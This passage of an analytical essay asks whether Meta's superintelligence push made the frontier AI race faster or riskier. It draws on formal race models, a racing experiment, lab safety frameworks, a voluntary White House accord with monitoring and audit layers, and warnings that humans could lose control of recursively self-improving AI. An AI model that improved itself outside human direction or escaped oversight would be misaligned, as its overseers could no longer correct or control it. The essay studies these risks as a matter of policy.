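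There was also very little time for an effect to appear. Meta says it took 14 months to get from the start of its overhaul to Muse Wonder, and it had more money than almost anyone. A rival that responded to Meta in August 2025 by ordering chips might have received them in the summer of 2026, trained a model on them that autumn and released it around the end of the year. Most models in the table's second column came from decisions labs made before Meta's first offers or soon after. Any effect of the 2025 hiring on the pace of research would mostly appear from late 2026 onwards.

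By then Meta's influence was even harder to isolate, because AI models were doing a growing part of the research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, according to a summary by Globaia. Labs also had far more computing power than a year earlier, for reasons that mostly had little to do with Meta. If the ECI turns sharply upwards in 2027, Meta will be one of several possible causes, and the index alone won't show how much it contributed.

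## Whether a well-funded extra competitor makes the race less safe

Even if Meta's push didn't speed up AI progress, it could have made AI development more dangerous by leading the labs to spend less on safety. In most formal models of AI races, an additional, equally strong competitor raises the risk of a disaster. Meta didn't quite fit that description in 2025, because it was already in the race with its Llama models and was behind the leaders.

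### A race in which only the winner's safety matters

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The risk then depends only on the winner's precautions, because its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

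A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and a team's own success is worth 1. Another team's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much a team minds losing. If the winner's safety level is *S*, the expected payoffs are as follows, in the compact form that Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give them:

- winner: *S*
- every other team: (1 − *e*) × *S*

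Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. With *n* teams, all choose the same safety level *S*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *eS*, so the cut raises its expected payoff by 0.01 × *eS*/*μ*. But if the team was going to win anyway, the cut only makes its AI more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.01 × 1/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, at *S* = *μ*/(*en*), or don't cut at all if that comes to 1 or more.

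With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, three teams choose a safety level of 0.67, and the risk of disaster is 33%. When a fourth team joins, the safety level falls to 0.5 and the risk rises to 50%. Each team is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to harm it, but it gains as much as before from reducing safety.

The risk also depends on what the teams know about one another:

| What each team knows | Risk with three teams | Risk with four teams |
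|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody's capability | 33% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 63% | 68% |
| Everyone's capability | 53% | 61% |

A fourth team makes the race more dangerous in every row, but other inputs can reverse that. If *μ* is 5, skill matters much more than skipping precautions. If each team also knows only its own capability, a fourth team lowers the risk from 1.6% to 1.25%, because only weak teams take risks and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

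### Why each lab ignores part of the danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models how fast labs choose to move from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, labs divide their computing power among research on stronger AI, safety research and customers. Delay gives safety researchers more time to learn, which makes later AI systems less dangerous.

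The labs have two reasons to go faster than is good for them as a group. A catastrophe at any lab would destroy what all of them stand to gain, but if there are three labs, each takes into account only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. A lab that arrives earlier also has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, such as market leadership.

A lab therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the danger by at least *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. With Gan's inputs for three labs, the threshold is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If a common rule set the same research share for every lab, going faster would no longer help anyone win the prize, and the industry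 would take all of the danger into account. A reduction of 0.25% would then be enough to justify the delay.

Three racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they finish in 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

Gan's inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose *κ* so that racing labs would take 18 months. The model calculates how much a common rule would slow the labs from that pace, but it doesn't predict the pace itself. The rule's benefit also depends on the assumed danger of racing. If the chance of catastrophe under racing is 25% instead of 75%, the rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

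Adding labs speeds up the race if the total danger at a given research share stays the same however many labs there are:

| Number of labs | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 months | 81% |

Each new lab gives the others another rival, and each lab then takes a smaller share of the danger into account. Gan also considers the case where every lab adds its own fixed amount of danger. In that case, the incentive to race for the prize is strongest with three labs and weaker with more, so each lab may slow down when a fourth joins. Total risk still rises with every lab added, from one to five, because each is another place where something can go wrong.

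Labs would have no incentive to race if they all published their capability findings immediately, because they would all build on the same knowledge and none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also move the whole industry forward, so each would take account of all the danger it added. The labs would then choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. Gan notes that real releases fall short of this because labs publish late and keep some research private, and because what they publish also informs foreign rivals.

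Legal liability could work similarly. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) argues that a race stops only if the racers themselves bear the cost of ruin, and calculates how much liability that would take.

### Extra money for a firm already in the race

Meta's push put more money into an existing competitor. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) treats this case separately from the entry of a new firm. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, they put more of it into speed, and existential risk rises. When each firm gets more resources, artificial general intelligence always arrives sooner, but the risk can rise or fall. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from UChicago News, explains that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because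 they can then do more safety work while also moving faster.

When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even if they expect the race to leave them worse off. Dziuda argues that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

Calling Meta's hiring from rivals a "transfer" therefore seems to understate its potential harm. When Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, the total number in the industry stayed about the same, but they were spread across a larger number of serious contenders. In this model, that alone shifts effort from safety to speed. The result on extra money is harder to apply because it concerns a change in every firm's resources, and Meta mainly increased its own budget.

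### When a leader would slow down for a follower

Competition doesn't always rule out restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from zero to a maximum. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate below that maximum. Whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms can either race permanently or "pace", which means keeping level with safety knowledge.

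Whether firms race or keep to a safe pace depends on how dangerous racing is. Let *g* be the speed at which safety improves, as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Let *α* be how much a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β* how much its rival's progress lowers them. If the danger is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), lasting restraint is impossible. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, permanent racing is no longer worthwhile, and the firms can keep to a safe pace. Between those limits, both racing and restraint are stable. With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

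In the middle range, the outcome depends on what a firm expects its rival to do. In one of the paper's examples, the danger is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead. If the leader expects its rival to race whatever happens, it earns 0.345 by racing and 0.340 by slowing down until the rival catches up, so it races. If it expects the rival to slow down after catching up, it does better by waiting.

Even in the cooperative outcome, the follower runs at full speed until it catches up. So a lab trying hard to catch up, as Meta was, doesn't by itself stop the leaders from slowing down. The leaders' decision depends on what they think Meta would do once it caught up.

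Secrecy makes restraint harder because, if firms can see only the models a rival has released, one can build a lead in private before the other responds. In the middle range, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if the delay between building a model and releasing it is short enough.

### An experiment on falling behind

Meta was behind in 2025, so it matters whether falling behind makes people careless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this with 338 participants, who raced in pairs. In each round, a player chose "Safe" and moved one step, or "Unsafe" and moved one and a half steps for a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further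 round had a 20% chance of being the last.

The experiment did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Players facing a 90% maximum risk chose "Unsafe" about as often as those facing 60%, and a separate test of players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

The result about falling behind came from a later, exploratory analysis. The clearest influence was the opponent's last move. If a player was otherwise equally likely to choose either option, an "Unsafe" move by the opponent raised the chance of choosing "Unsafe" to about 65%. Being one step behind had a smaller effect, raising that chance from 50% to about 57% if both players had chosen "Safe" in the previous round. This effect was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. Among players who had just chosen "Unsafe" themselves, being behind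 slightly lowered the chance of choosing it again.

The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that carelessness spreads between competitors than that competitors who are behind are more careless. It suggests that Meta could make its rivals less careful by visibly cutting corners, even while its own models were behind. But the result may not apply to AI labs, which have safety teams, lawyers and regulators, unlike people playing a short game for small sums.

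### How well the models fit Meta

Meta was already one of the competing labs before June 2025, so comparing a race of three labs with a race of four overstates the effect of its superintelligence push. That comparison would be more relevant if Meta would otherwise have dropped out after Llama 4, but its spending plans that spring suggest it would have stayed in. The push mainly gave Meta's AI work more researchers and a more ambitious aim.

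The effect on safety also depends on the competitor's position. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its capability lead over the second team divided by *e*. Teams further back don't affect it. The table uses invented capabilities, with *e* = 0.5 and Meta starting in third place at 0.4.

| What happens | Leader | Second team | Gap | Risk of disaster |
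|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting position | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 60% |
| Meta improves to 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 60% |
| Meta improves to 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 (Meta) | 0.1 | 80% |
| Meta's hiring weakens the leader | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 80% |
| Meta's hiring weakens the second team | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 40% |

While Meta stays in third place, its improvement doesn't change how much risk the leader has to take. This was roughly the situation for most of 2025 and 2026, when Meta was months behind the best models and the leaders had closer rivals to worry about. If Meta reached second place, the leader would have to take more risks to stay ahead.

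Hiring from the leading lab can make the race more dangerous, because a smaller lead gives that lab less room to be careful. Taking staff from its nearest rival can have the opposite effect. Meta took most of its well-known recruits from OpenAI, which was at or near the front at the time, so by this reasoning its hiring was more likely to add to the danger. The effect must have been small, since OpenAI stayed in the leading group.

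Unlike any real lab, the leader in this model is certain to win and knows its margin. In the summer of 2025, an OpenAI executive could not rule out that Meta, with its money and new researchers, would catch up within a year. That worry could have put pressure on rivals before Meta's models were competitive. Chen's June memo shows that OpenAI's leaders were worried about losing staff, but it doesn't show that they cut safety work.

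Meta's move away from open weights could in principle matter more than its larger budget. Under Gan's ideal of full publication, no lab can get ahead, so a lab that stops publishing restores some of the incentive to race. But Llama was far from that ideal, because open weights give others a finished model without the research findings behind it. Meta was also behind, so it couldn't create shared knowledge at the frontier by itself while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept their best models closed.

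Meta's decision to sell access to Muse Spark instead of giving the model away probably affected Meta more than its rivals. A technical lead became worth more to Meta, which gave it the same commercial reason to hurry as the other labs. Its rivals can also see less of how its models work. But anyone who downloads an open model can strip out its safeguards, so keeping a powerful model closed may prevent some misuse.

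### What critics say about Meta's part

Dziuda makes the broadest case against another strong competitor, telling UChicago News that "the more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes". This applies to Meta, but she was speaking about competition in general, and her model treats a richer firm differently from an additional one. The best counterargument is that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and several Chinese labs were already competing, and a sixth or seventh serious contender adds less pressure than a second or third.

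Two American commentators criticised Meta and its rivals in November 2026, after a warning from Wang about superintelligence. Jon Favreau, formerly Barack Obama's chief speechwriter, wanted elected politicians to stop the frontier labs from giving superintelligent machines control over humanity. The broadcaster Megyn Kelly mentioned Meta alongside Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk, and asked how many more warnings people needed. Lichtenberg (2026) quotes both in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*. Both object to what all the labs are building, and would have the same objection even if Meta had no influence on the others.

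Other critics mainly blame a leading lab. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) accuses Anthropic of racing towards AI that can build its own successors. If that is right, Meta has added little to the danger, because Anthropic was ahead of it and was responding mainly to OpenAI and Google. But followers can share the blame, because a leader that wants to slow down has to consider who would overtake it.

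LeCun predicts that large language models will reach a dead end. If he is right, a faster race to improve them would not end in superintelligence, which is another reason to think that Meta's push changed little. His prediction has become harder to believe since November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and computer checks confirmed the proof. A language model can also cause serious harm without becoming superintelligent, for example by helping someone carry out a cyberattack.

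### Meta's safety record

Meta published its first *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025, four months before its superintelligence push. The framework covers catastrophic harm from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons. Meta promises to stop developing a model if it poses a "critical" risk that the company can't reduce, and not to release a model that poses a "high" risk until it has lowered that risk.

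Under Meta's rules, a model poses a critical risk if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the standard depends partly on what competitors have released. If a rival has already released a model that gives useful help with a biological weapon, a new Meta model that gives the same help may no longer count as unique, and Meta could release it. Each lab could then cite the others' releases to justify its own, and their standards would loosen as models become more capable.

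The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave Meta an F in December 2024, before the push began, and a D in July 2025, just after. In the July edition, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Meta's July grade came too early to reflect much of what Wang's new division had done, but it shows that the lab about to receive the most new money had weaker safety practices than the three it was chasing. If Meta caught up without improving its safety practices, the average level of care at the frontier would fall even if its rivals changed nothing.

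Two rivals loosened their safety commitments and mentioned competition, but Meta probably didn't cause either change. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, two months before Meta's Scale deal. The new version allows OpenAI to relax some requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Meta could still affect OpenAI's safeguards later by releasing such a system.

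In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". The change came after Meta's push and is the clearest example of race pressure weakening a safety promise. But Meta's best model on the market was still Llama 4, so Kaplan was much more likely referring to OpenAI and Google.

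### Zuckerberg and the calls to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei called on the labs to slow the development of more capable AI so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, soon supported the idea, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the American government to support international work on it.

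Zuckerberg did not join them, saying it was up to each company to make its own technology safe (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). A month earlier he had published an essay that stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this phrase as an example of the belief that the United States and China are in a race, and argues that such a race encourages both countries to neglect safety and could end with humans losing control of AI.

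This may be the most important way Meta affects safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader slows down only if it expects the follower to do the same after catching up. Zuckerberg's remarks give Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a reason to doubt that Meta would slow down. The push also makes his refusal matter more, because the other labs could more easily ignore a holdout with no chance of reaching the frontier.

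However, the other labs' support for slowing down was only a statement of intent. Gan's calculations suggest that voluntary promises about speed would not last, because each lab would gain by breaking them. If one of three labs cut its capability research almost to zero, its rivals would reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. The same cut by all three would lower it to 6%. Even if Zuckerberg had agreed to slow down, the labs would have needed a way to enforce the agreement.

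### The September 2026 accord

Meta did accept shared safety checks. In August 2026 it attended a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and others, and the meeting produced a voluntary framework for reviewing new models, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. On 29 September, Meta, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

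Gan describes the four layers of control that each company promised to set up:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. It also doesn't limit how fast a company develops AI, so Zuckerberg could sign it without changing his position on slowing down.

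In Gan's model, the accord would lower the danger but not slow the race. Suppose it led every lab to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power. The racing labs would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. If the labs also followed a common rule on speed, it would be 4%. The model probably exaggerates how much computing power labs would take from customers, because it assumes that customers bring in no money during the race, and real labs could hardly ignore that revenue.

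If the signatories keep their promises, the accord could change more at Meta than at Anthropic or OpenAI, because Meta's earlier safety grades were lower. An outside auditor might find problems that a lab hurrying to catch up would miss. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results, so rivals and the public may not learn whether Meta has improved.

### Wang's warning

Wang wrote on X on 22 November 2026, in response to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that "superintelligence is arriving". He expected AI models to become intelligent enough to automate all AI research. He found it hard to imagine humans keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI keeps improving itself without human direction, or over an AI a thousand times more capable than people in every field (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence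 on humans*). He also criticised people in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable.

When readers reacted with alarm, Wang defended Meta's record. According to Lichtenberg, he said that Meta had delayed a Muse model by months and that Zuckerberg wanted most computing power to go to serving customers rather than to AI that improves itself. The delay is weak evidence of caution unless Meta shows that safety was the reason, since Meta had earlier delayed Behemoth because of the model's quality.

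Zuckerberg's preference for using computing power to serve customers could slow Meta's research if Meta acted on it. In Gan's calculations, a lab that cuts research from 50% to 25% of its computing power finishes about four months later. But Meta doesn't publish how it divides its computing power, and its total is growing quickly. If the total doubled while the share for research fell from 60% to 40%, Meta would have a third more computing power for research than before.

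These statements fall short of support for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Wang warned about self-improvement without constraints, which doesn't exclude a version that Meta considers controlled, and a preference for serving customers doesn't rule out other uses of the chips. In September, the American congressman Ro Khanna had proposed a much stricter bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Such a law would also bind Meta's rivals, so Meta could support it without fear of falling further behind. Meta might even gain, because the leaders could no longer use their best models to extend their lead.
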